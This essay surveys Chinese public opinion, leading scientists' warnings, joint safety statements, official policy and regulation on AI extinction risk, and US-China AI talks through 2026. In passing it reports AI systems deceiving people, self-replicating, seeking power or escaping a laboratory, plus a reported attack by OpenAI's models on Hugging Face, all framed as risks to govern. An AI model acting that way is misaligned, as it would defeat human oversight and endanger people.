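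This explanation has the best support in the cross-country data. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG report, a clear majority considered current safeguards sufficient in six countries: India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. The same six had the largest shares of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Across all respondents, the correlation between considering regulation adequate and trusting AI was 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations between benefits and trust were lower, at 0.42 to 0.57.

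Even so, liking AI may lead people to consider the rules adequate, rather than the other way around. Questions about government safeguards are also among the most likely to produce self-censorship, and four of the six countries, including China, have authoritarian governments. India and Nigeria do not, so self-censorship can't explain the whole pattern.

Finally, the New York Times article points to how governments and industry leaders talk about AI. A 2019 study of Chinese media use by Cui and Wu, again cited by Brauner and colleagues, gives this some support. It found that media use was associated with how beneficial people thought AI was, but not with how risky they thought it was. Brauner and colleagues suggest this may be because the government controls the media, which portray AI favourably. The media had less influence on people for whom AI was personally relevant.

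### Extinction is missing from the questionnaires

The blog post that quotes the New York Times has "no Doomers" in its title, although the figures it cites are about benefits and risks in general. Neither of the two big international surveys appears to have included a question about extinction. The Melbourne team asked about 13 possible negative outcomes, from hacking to environmental damage, but not about the end of humanity. The AI Index charts 11 statements from Ipsos's questionnaire, none of which mentions a catastrophe. Most concern "products and services", which makes respondents think of apps and appliances.

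Optimism about such products is weak evidence of what people think about extinction. Some of the 69 percent who told the Melbourne team that benefits outweigh risks could, like many of Zeng and Sun's respondents, also see an existential risk, and some of the 10 percent who said risks outweigh benefits may have been thinking only of their jobs. The closest Chinese equivalent to YouGov's question about the end of the human race is still the one in the student survey, which covered only two universities.

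## What leading Chinese scientists say in public

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have pointed to the risk of human extinction from AI in speeches and signed statements. An ordinary survey would not work well for such a small group. Questions about their field, institute and honours would identify many of them, so their answers would not be confidential.

### The scientists who warn of extinction

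Andrew Yao has given the starkest warnings. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and heads an institute and the College of AI at Tsinghua University. President Xi Jinping praised his scientific work in a public letter in 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Carnegie Endowment).

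Yao's warning assumes that nobody acts, and he gave no date or probability. He thought the destruction could come either from the nature of the machines or from malicious people. He was more specific in June 2025, when MIRI quotes him as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and as calling for attention to "existential risks". According to zhangxinyue (2025), a reporter for the business site TMTPost, he also spoke about the growing digital divide at the next World AI Conference, a month later.

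Zeng Yi, who ran the two Chinese surveys of researchers and professionals, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. His reason was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought finding such reasons might take decades. In April 2026 he told a panel convened by US senator Bernie Sanders that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical method for doing so.

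Both statements are about the lack of a solution, not the likelihood of a disaster. Some of Zeng's other remarks are more cautious than they look. In a 2024 interview he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, but he attributed the prediction of danger to others, saying that "many people believe" it would compete with humans for resources and endanger their survival. He evidently takes that view seriously.

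Xue Lan's policy views are close to those of Yao and Zeng. He is a Tsinghua professor of public policy with a background in engineering, and he advises the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue also chaired the government advisory body that in 2021 called for AI to stay under human control at all times, and he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good.

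It is harder to tell how much Xue himself fears extinction, because the strongest wording comes from texts he wrote or signed with others. MIRI lists him with Yao and Zeng as having expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI, but it quotes him only as complaining that international agreements on AI are fragmented. At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, he argued that developers should be encouraged to release AI as open source, which lets anyone download and modify it. He said that people who intend to do evil will find a way in any case, according to the translation in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* by Bit Wise (2024), an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Many people who fear catastrophic misuse take a stricter view of open source, because a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it.

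On the same panel, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, said he had heard at a closed-door meeting that 95 percent of research and development spending on equipment for nuclear power plants goes into safety. He asked whether AI developers shouldn't spend at least 10 or 15 percent on safety, "because this technology may also lead to human extinction." Zhang, who does not oppose AI, also said that today's technology was still far from its limits and that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, had shocked him with how much it understood of the physical world.

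### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Three other senior scientists have spoken often about AI safety but have received less attention in the West. Logogram describes their views at length, drawing mostly on Chinese-language sources.

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and Zhang Hongjiang's successor as chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, expects machines to overtake people and has mixed feelings about it. In a 2015 article, he argued that a "superbrain" could work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humans and that humanity would merge into it. But he admitted he might be too optimistic and that the machines could turn out to be "angels or devils".

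By 2021 Huang and six co-authors had named three sources of risk from artificial general intelligence: people cannot interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and the system's "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. Logogram finds the paper muddled because it uses "consciousness" to mean an ability to learn efficiently in one place and something like a will to evade control in another. Huang has also distinguished sudden dangers that everybody notices at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He counts the flood of low-quality text from language models among the slow dangers.

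Huang has given no sign of regretting his signature on the 2023 pause letter. But in mid-2025 he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. He has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubted this would happen. His own academy has not been a major source of safety research. Logogram suggests that Huang may think a wonderful outcome more likely than a disastrous one, which would fit both his signature and his enthusiasm.

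Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute. His main complaint is that work on AI safety lags behind work on capability. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which every gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The law is hard to apply because neither quantity has an agreed unit, and the angle of the line depends on the units.

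Zhou and his co-authors also sort safety techniques into three layers. Techniques in the lowest layer train a system to behave roughly as intended, those in the middle let people intervene in how it works, and those at the top have the system reflect on its own conduct and values. Logogram points out that some of the entries, such as understanding a model's internal workings, are research goals more than working methods. But Zhou does put resources into safety, and his laboratory produces much of China's best research on testing AI for dangerous capabilities.

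Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks that AI that learns from data is unreliable, hard to explain and hard to control. Even before ChatGPT, he called this an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. At a 2022 conference in Wuzhen, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots' intelligence approached their own, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

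Zhang was talking about neural networks that behave in ways their makers can't predict, though out of context his words could be read as a warning about extinction. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and was more concerned about fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings).

Zhang also takes the more distant danger seriously. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he seems to mean goals and plans of its own, and he expects people to lose control of machines that are more intelligent than they are. He thinks some of this is unavoidable, because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent and so can't be completely obedient. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise such problems.

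### Doubts about large language models

Many leading Chinese scientists doubt that large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT, will lead to human-level AI on their own. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected these scientists' statements in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

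Zhu Songchun, the bluntest of these scientists, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which he founded on the premise that language models are a dead end. He compares China's achievements with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He thinks the models lack causal reasoning and any real structure for thought, and that making them bigger won't help.

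Others are less dismissive. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu and has designed several language models, thinks larger models will keep improving but that human-level AI will also need a body to learn about the world. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who head institutes at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, say that artificial networks bear little resemblance to the brain, which has many types of neuron and specialised parts. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complains that the models use too much data and computing power and don't detect their own errors.

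A scientist can consistently believe that today's models won't lead to general intelligence and that general intelligence will be dangerous once somebody finds another route to it. Three of the people in CSET's study, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin, have signed warnings about AI. Zeng thinks AI will be truly beneficial only if it mirrors the structure of the human brain, and he is trying to build general AI that way. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, says language models can't truly understand the physical world, but he has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

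Doubts about how far AI will advance can still make the danger seem less urgent. Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told the March 2024 panel that AI would probably not match human understanding and imagination within 10 or 20 years. He also thought it might surpass people in most jobs. Zhang Hongjiang said that people who expected the current approach to stop producing progress soon were not "real practitioners".

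Of these scientists, Zhu comes closest to dismissing the fear of AI, though he treats it as a reasonable response to bad design. He says that concern about the threat from AI comes mainly from distrust of large models, and that people trust a system when they believe in its abilities and recognise its values as their own. He proposes a different kind of AI that has values built in and acts on them. Hannas and colleagues note that this would also suit China's leaders, since the values could be those of the Communist Party.

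It is hard to find public statements by leading Chinese scientists that flatly reject the idea that AI could cause human extinction. This is only weak evidence that few of them reject it, because a scientist who finds the idea silly has little reason to speak publicly about it.

CSET's study can't show how common scepticism about language models is either. To check the public statements against published research, the team searched for papers by Chinese authors on language models and general AI. They found 78, rejected 15 as off topic and picked out 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. But researchers who work on a technology's shortcomings often believe in it. Yang Zhilin, who co-wrote one of the 24 papers, runs Moonshot AI, a company that builds large language models. Zhang Hongjiang recommended that the panel's audience read Yang on why the models were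 still far from their limits.

The statements are also getting old. CSET published its study in January 2025, the same month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model designed to reason step by step. Some of the scientists who complained about weak reasoning may have changed their minds since.

### Joint statements from 2023 to 2026

Chinese scientists have joined foreign colleagues in a series of public statements. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Zeng Yi signed it, along with other Chinese academics and industry leaders.

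Five of the later statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Yao and Zhang Yaqin started this series of meetings in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the United States. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the meetings to the Cold War conference of scientists that won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in arms control.

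| Date | Joint act | Main demand or subject | Chinese scientists who took part include |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Six-month pause in training the most powerful AI | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Extinction risk as a global priority | Zeng Yi |
| October 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Coordinated global action on AI safety | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Red lines for AI development | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang |
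| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | AI safety as a global public good | Andrew Yao |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Misaligned AI | Andrew Yao |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin |
| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin |

The last column is incomplete, but it shows how often the same people appear. Yao took part in six of the eight, so the growing number of statements is weak evidence that more scientists are becoming worried.

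The Beijing meeting produced the most concrete demands. The participants proposed "red lines" prohibiting AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The red line on replication and self-improvement applies only to systems that act without "explicit human approval and assistance", as quoted by Silicon UK, so the scientists did not object to people deliberately using AI to improve other AI. They also wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

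On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from FAR.AI, the research group behind the meeting's organiser, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The announcement doesn't name the officials, and an organiser would want to report a favourable response.

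Li Hang also attended the Beijing dialogue, according to Bit Wise. The same month, he told an audience that AI was a long way from matching people in some respects, and he evidently saw no conflict between that view and discussing extreme risks. Taking part shows that a scientist considers the subject worth two days of discussion, and signing shows that they accept the wording, but neither shows how likely they think a disaster is.

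The call to prohibit superintelligence goes further than the red lines because it covers a whole class of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, counted almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Yaqin among the Chinese signatories.

By contrast, the London statement of April 2026 is mostly about people misusing AI. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected that within a year, groups and individuals with minimal resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could before. They expected the same to happen more slowly in biology, where attacks could cause mass casualties. They asked governments and developers to make a legally binding agreement on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing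 before release and, if necessary, a delay.

These are catastrophic risks, and the statement doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". Loss of control over autonomous AI appears near the end, among the broader risks ahead. Yao and Zhang Yaqin had called for a prohibition on superintelligence only six months earlier, so they probably hadn't stopped worrying about it. The participants may have chosen the threat they thought most urgent, or the one on which China and the United States were most likely to cooperate.

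### How the scientists got an institution

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the clearest practical result of these scientists' efforts. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI, at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. China sent a delegation, and some leading Chinese AI thinkers began to want a similar institute in China. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in response to comments by Max Tegmark, a scientist based in the United States.

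For months it was unclear who would run such a body. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutions, and several websites claimed to represent China's AI safety institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one the association later took. The association launched at a side event of the Paris AI summit, where Xue Lan introduced it and Yao gave a keynote, according to *AI Safety in China #19*.

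The result was a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. This meant the government didn't have to choose among the rivals. The association is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number. Yao, Xue and Zeng are its most prominent scientists. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua, is its best-known public advocate, although its website doesn't mention her.

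The association's programme included existential risk from the start. A document it shared in Paris proposed early warning thresholds for AI "that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But when Singer and colleagues published their account in June 2025, the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by contrast, had started with more than 100 staff and about £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English, and its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

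Singer and colleagues believe that the scientists' concern is genuine, but that the government backed them largely because it wanted a part in the global discussion. They say the association holds a minority position in Chinese AI policy, where development and competitiveness come first. This is the best available estimate of where these scientists stand among their peers in policy, though it is based on informed judgement rather than a count.

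### Who gets quoted

Some of China's top AI scientists have said they fear that AI could cause human extinction. They give reasons that experts elsewhere would recognise, such as deception by AI systems and the lack of any proven way to control a superior intelligence. A few sincere statements like these are enough to show that Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, was wrong when he told a Congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the dangers of AI.

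Public warnings from leading scientists don't show how many of their colleagues agree. If China had 500 scientists of this standing and 20 of them warned publicly about extinction, readers would see the same 20 warnings whether 20 of the 500 shared the fear or 400 did.

Chinese scientists who worry about AI are also more likely to come to foreign attention. When the organisers of a panel on AI and extinction look for Chinese speakers, they invite people who have already spoken about it, and the resulting publicity makes those people easier to find next time. Zeng and Xue, who both appeared with Sanders, were already leading figures in the association, and a Chinese scientist who thought the subject premature had little chance of being invited. Wong (2026) then used the panel to introduce the case for cooperation between the two countries in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing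 Human Extinction?*

Advocacy groups also select what they quote. MIRI compiled its memo to show that China is willing to coordinate on AI, so it left out Xue's support for open source and Yao's remarks on the digital divide. The quotations have footnotes that readers can check, and MIRI has corrected a wrong founding date for the association that appeared in the memo's July 2026 version. But because everyone quoted in the memo agrees, readers might overestimate how much Chinese scientists agree in general. More neutral writers are selective too. Logogram chose Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, and CSET sought out critics of language models.

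Some worried scientists may also stay quiet for political reasons. The government wants rapid AI development, and a researcher whose institute depends on that policy may prefer not to discuss human extinction. More scientists could therefore be concerned than speak out, and there is no way to tell from the speeches how many more.

Chinese experts have considerable room to speak for themselves on questions that the leadership has not yet settled, so what they choose to say is some guide to what they think. Logogram accepts that prominent scientists avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat messages on its behalf, and that some may talk about AI safety to join an international club of far-sighted experts. But most of the speeches it cites were in Chinese, for audiences in China, and were not promoted abroad, so they would make poor propaganda for foreigners.

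In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly about AI and loss of control, apparently for the first time, although a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* considers it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about misaligned AI. A scientist who warns about loss of control today could be following Xi's lead. Huang's 2015 article, Zhang Bo's 2022 speech and Zeng's 2023 briefing all predate Xi's remarks, so they are better evidence of personal conviction than anything these scientists say from now on.

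## What officials and policy documents say

Most of the public evidence about Chinese officials' views on AI comes from plans, technical standards, speeches and statements to other governments, rather than from surveys like those of local officials in the United States. In these texts, officials treat AI mainly as a source of growth, a threat to political stability and an area of competition with the United States, and hardly mention human extinction. Since July 2026, though, some senior officials, including Xi Jinping, have warned publicly about losing control of AI.

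The order in which officials list their concerns is only a rough guide to what worries them most. Corvino and Li asked students to rank risks, but no one asks officials to do so. They may begin with the subject their ministry handles, or with whatever their superiors have recently emphasised.

### A search for statements about extreme risk

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. They began the Chinese search with 通用人工智能, the usual term for artificial general intelligence. In the results they found further keywords, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, or making an AI system's aims match what people intend). They prioritized government officials and senior people at universities that regularly advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent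 in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version.

They found experts in both countries who were concerned about artificial general intelligence, intelligence explosions and AI systems that escape human control. They attributed concern about existential risk in China to "some influential minority" of scholars. They also found a worry in China, but not in the United States, that AI might produce text the Communist Party forbids.

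The study has less evidence about Chinese policymakers than about scientists. None of its seven Chinese quotations on safety and security comes from a named politician. Four come from academics, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin, and three from a single technical standard. Three of the five American quotations on the same subject come from members of Congress. One of them, Representative Beyer, said that the country must not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity.

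The quotations are only illustrations, so these counts are weak evidence by themselves. But Wasil and Durgin were looking for statements by officials, and they would presumably have quoted a Chinese minister discussing extinction if they had found one.

The most important official text in the collection is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which China signed along with the United States and 27 other countries. It says that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By signing it, the Chinese government accepted misaligned AI as a possible danger almost three years before Xi's speech, at least in a text that 29 governments could agree on.

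The study can't show how common such views are in either country, because a search for "existential risk" misses anyone who considers the idea too remote to discuss. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that they looked for statements recognizing extreme risks, not debates about how likely those risks were, and that their method was subjective. They also had no access to private discussions, which may matter more in China, where officials rarely disagree in public.

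### Plans and speeches up to July 2026

China's best-known statement of principle on AI is the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议) of October 2023. It opens by mentioning huge opportunities, then risks that are hard to foresee, and calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security. Its first proposal is that AI should serve humanity's common well-being, and it supports using AI against climate change and biodiversity loss. Its second, on sovereignty, is that countries should not use a lead in AI to manipulate public opinion abroad, spread false information or interfere in another country's politics.

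Wasil and Durgin quote other proposals from the initiative, including testing AI systems according to their level of risk, setting up an international institution under the United Nations and making AI technology available as open source. The initiative lists "controllability" among the qualities AI should have, along with safety, reliability and fairness. But much of it is about how countries should treat each other, as one would expect from a document that China presented at an international forum.

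The AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 is more technical. According to *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, it separates risks in the technology itself, such as bias and vulnerability to attack, from risks in how people use AI. It also covers training data, computing infrastructure and supply chains. Sorting risks by where they arise helps engineers fix them, but it doesn't show which ones the drafters feared most.

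Officials have ambitious plans for using AI. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, summarises the "AI Plus" programme that the State Council set out in 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with applications from farming to care for the elderly. These plans may suggest that officials don't expect AI to become uncontrollable soon, since that would be a good reason to hesitate before building it into so much of the economy.

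At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and risks that China has never met before, as quoted in 张's opinion piece *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. The article's own list of risks includes biased algorithms, misuse of data, leaks of private information, deepfakes and lost jobs, and ends with "and even" (乃至) loss of control. The last item is the most extreme outcome but not necessarily the least important, which is another reason not to read such lists as rankings.

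On 17 July 2026, Xi went further in a speech at the World AI Conference. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that one of his four proposals was to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable. He wanted AI to always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and an emergency response system. He also said countries should promptly improve their measures against loss of control, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

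These remarks don't show that Xi fears human extinction. The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, can describe a skidding car or a forest fire, and it doesn't imply that a machine has aims of its own. Xinhua's reporters illustrated the danger of neglecting risk with biased algorithms, people who see only opinions they already share, and the misuse of data. They also assured readers that safety did not mean putting AI in shackles. But biased algorithms alone would be an unlikely reason for a system of early warnings and emergency responses, so Xi probably also had larger and more sudden dangers in mind.

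### Two official lists from September 2026

Two officials published lists of AI risks within two weeks of each other. Wang Lihong, a deputy bureau director at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, gave hers at a press conference, as reported in 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who heads China's main intelligence agency, gave his in an essay. The financial news site JRJ reprints his list at length in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

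| Place in the list | Wang Lihong, 1 September | Chen Yixin, 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical weaknesses that are hard to remove and make AI unreliable | Political security, including deepfakes, rumours and hostile propaganda |
| 2 | Leaps in the abilities of models, with a risk of "extreme loss of control" | Cyberattacks that are easier, cheaper and more automatic |
| 3 | New dangers from fast-changing applications | Espionage and leaks of sensitive data |
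| 4 | Misuse that harms social order and ethics | Foreign monopolies and technology controls |
| 5 | Technological hegemony | Strain on social governance, including opaque algorithms and outdated laws |
| 6 | | Changes in warfare |

Chen's essay is the more detailed. He wrote that more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and that hostile forces could use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. On cyberattacks, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and described a new stage in which AI fights AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls the essay one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

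Thorbecke, a foreign commentator, points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen doesn't mention human extinction. On her reading, his top concern is harm to social stability, followed by cyber threats that make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information.

She is right about extinction, but she blurs some distinctions in the rest of her summary. Chen's first heading is about the security of China's political system and ideology. Broader damage to society comes fifth, under a heading that includes bias and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. His second heading is mostly about attacks on critical infrastructure, and data theft comes under the third. Chen's main worry is therefore that enemies will use AI to weaken the Communist Party's rule, which is a narrower concern than social stability.

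Chen's silence on extinction also shouldn't be read as a reply to the American warnings of that month. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development on 12 September, one day before the essay appeared online. But the essay also ran in the eighth 2026 issue of the magazine *China Cyberspace*, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026). If that was the August issue, Chen must have finished writing before Amodei made his call.

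The two lists probably differ largely because Chen and Wang have different jobs. Chen's ministry deals with subversion and spies, which fill much of his essay. Wang's agency regulates the technology itself, so she had more reason to discuss models that behave in ways nobody intended. Neither list alone shows how much loss of control concerns Chinese officials, because Chen's would suggest that it doesn't concern them and Wang's would place it near the top of their concerns.

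Both lists include American dominance of AI or foreign restrictions on China's access to it. The students were not given this option when they ranked the risks of AI. Chinese officials see falling behind as one of the risks. This makes it harder to judge whether AI's benefits exceed its risks, because slowing down would reduce some risks but increase that one.

### Rules for companies in China

Speeches commit a government to little, so the rules companies must follow are better evidence of what officials consider urgent. Chan (2026) explains in *China is scared of AI* that developers must register most new public-facing models with the government and put them through a series of tests before release. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content and limit how humanlike chatbots can be. The amended Cybersecurity Law also covers AI, according to Xinhua.

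The technical standard that Wasil and Durgin quote shows how differently the authorities treat political content and loss of control. It comes from TC260, the leading body for national cybersecurity standards, and sets security requirements for services that generate text or images. A company must monitor what users type and suspend service to anyone who enters illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day.

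Under the same standard, companies should pay close attention to the long-term risks of AI and be cautious with any model that can deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. Scientists at the 2024 Beijing dialogue wanted red lines for these abilities, among others. But the clause doesn't include a test for deception or specify when a company must stop. An inspector could check a company's records to see whether it had suspended a user after three forbidden requests, but would struggle to prove that it had shown too little caution about self-replication.

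Rules that take effect when a model is released to the public also don't cover risks that arise earlier. They can keep a chatbot from discussing forbidden subjects, but they would not stop an AI system from escaping from a laboratory during training, before the company applied to register it.

Chen thinks the law lags behind the technology. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants specific laws on the research, development, application and oversight of AI, and a platform to monitor risks and issue early warnings. Laws on research and development could cover models before release. But in his essay he justifies monitoring mostly by what foreign governments and other hostile groups might do with AI, so a platform built to his design might not look for systems that act on their own.

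### Statements to other governments

Chinese officials talk more about cooperation and fairness when abroad. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing called for common development and security and said China took part in global governance "in a highly responsible manner", according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing ‘ideological lines’ in AI development*. The scientists who launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the same summit spoke far more directly about catastrophic and existential risks.

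A foreign ministry comment in September 2026 attracted more attention. Asked about Amodei's essay, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Several foreign reports presented this alongside American fears that AI could destroy humanity, which made it sound as if Guo had dismissed the danger.

In context, Guo may have meant fear of China, fear of AI, or both. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The state-run *Global Times* was clearer about its target, attacking the essay's "containment provisions" and comparing the essay to a Cold War playbook. Neither comment is an argument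 that AI is safe.

Ten days later, the two governments were talking about AI at the highest level. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the contacts that led to those talks. Officials first met for a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control, and in May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed to start a new dialogue between the governments.

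At the White House in September, Xi and Trump added a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The leaders were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

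Just before that meeting, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger one. Bessent's account is American, and Chinese officials may have different priorities for the talks. But their agreement to a channel for incidents involving AI models suggests they think such incidents could become dangerous enough to require alerting Washington.

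### Why extinction is not an official priority

Officials may think they can manage AI. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP in remarks published by Hürriyet Daily News that the government sees AI as "something closer to electricity or the automobile", useful to everyone and manageable through regulation. Lily Kuo's New York Times report, which appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), describes a blunter version of this confidence, in which Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and arresting those responsible.

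The AI Plus programme and the registration rules both fit Tse's account. So does Xi's phrase about AI as a "trusted tool", although he said only that AI *should* become one. Wang's warning fits less well, since regulators don't usually talk about "extreme loss of control" of cars. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, also wrote that defences for AI were still at an exploratory stage. The academy is a government research institute, so some people inside the system evidently doubt that existing methods are enough. Tse said that recent incidents and jumps in capability had made AI a higher priority for the government.

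Chan has a different explanation, which concerns timing. Some leaders of American AI companies think an intelligence explosion could begin soon. Chinese companies are also trying to use AI to build better AI, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly. Chan says they believe the critical moment is a long way off, and that Chinese policymakers "seem to share that outlook".

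The official statements above can neither confirm nor refute this, because none of them gives a date for human-level AI. Chan infers the policymakers' view from their emphasis on supply chains and adoption, but a government that thought powerful AI was near and wanted to build it first could emphasize the same things. If his explanation is right, and officials were calm because they thought powerful AI was far off, they should become more worried when the danger seems closer. Chan reports that Chinese state media widely covered the July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, and that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, presumably Wang, cited American incidents of this kind when warning about loss of control. But Xi had raised the subject in the same month as the attack, so the incidents can't easily explain the whole change.

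Suspicion of American motives is the explanation with the most direct support in official texts. In his July speech, Xi called for opposition to stretching the idea of national security in AI. Chen and Wang both listed foreign dominance as a risk, and Guo had made a similar complaint to reporters in Beijing in February 2025. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told AFP that China worries about "security" being used to restrict its technology. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to the Associated Press, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while limiting China's access to computing power.

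Suspicion explains why officials reject particular proposals better than it explains what they believe about AI. Sun, a policy scholar and not an official, has expressed both distrust of Washington and concern about AI. In the collection from his centre, he wrote that loss of control over advanced AI was a risk the two countries shared, and he listed it first among the technical risks.

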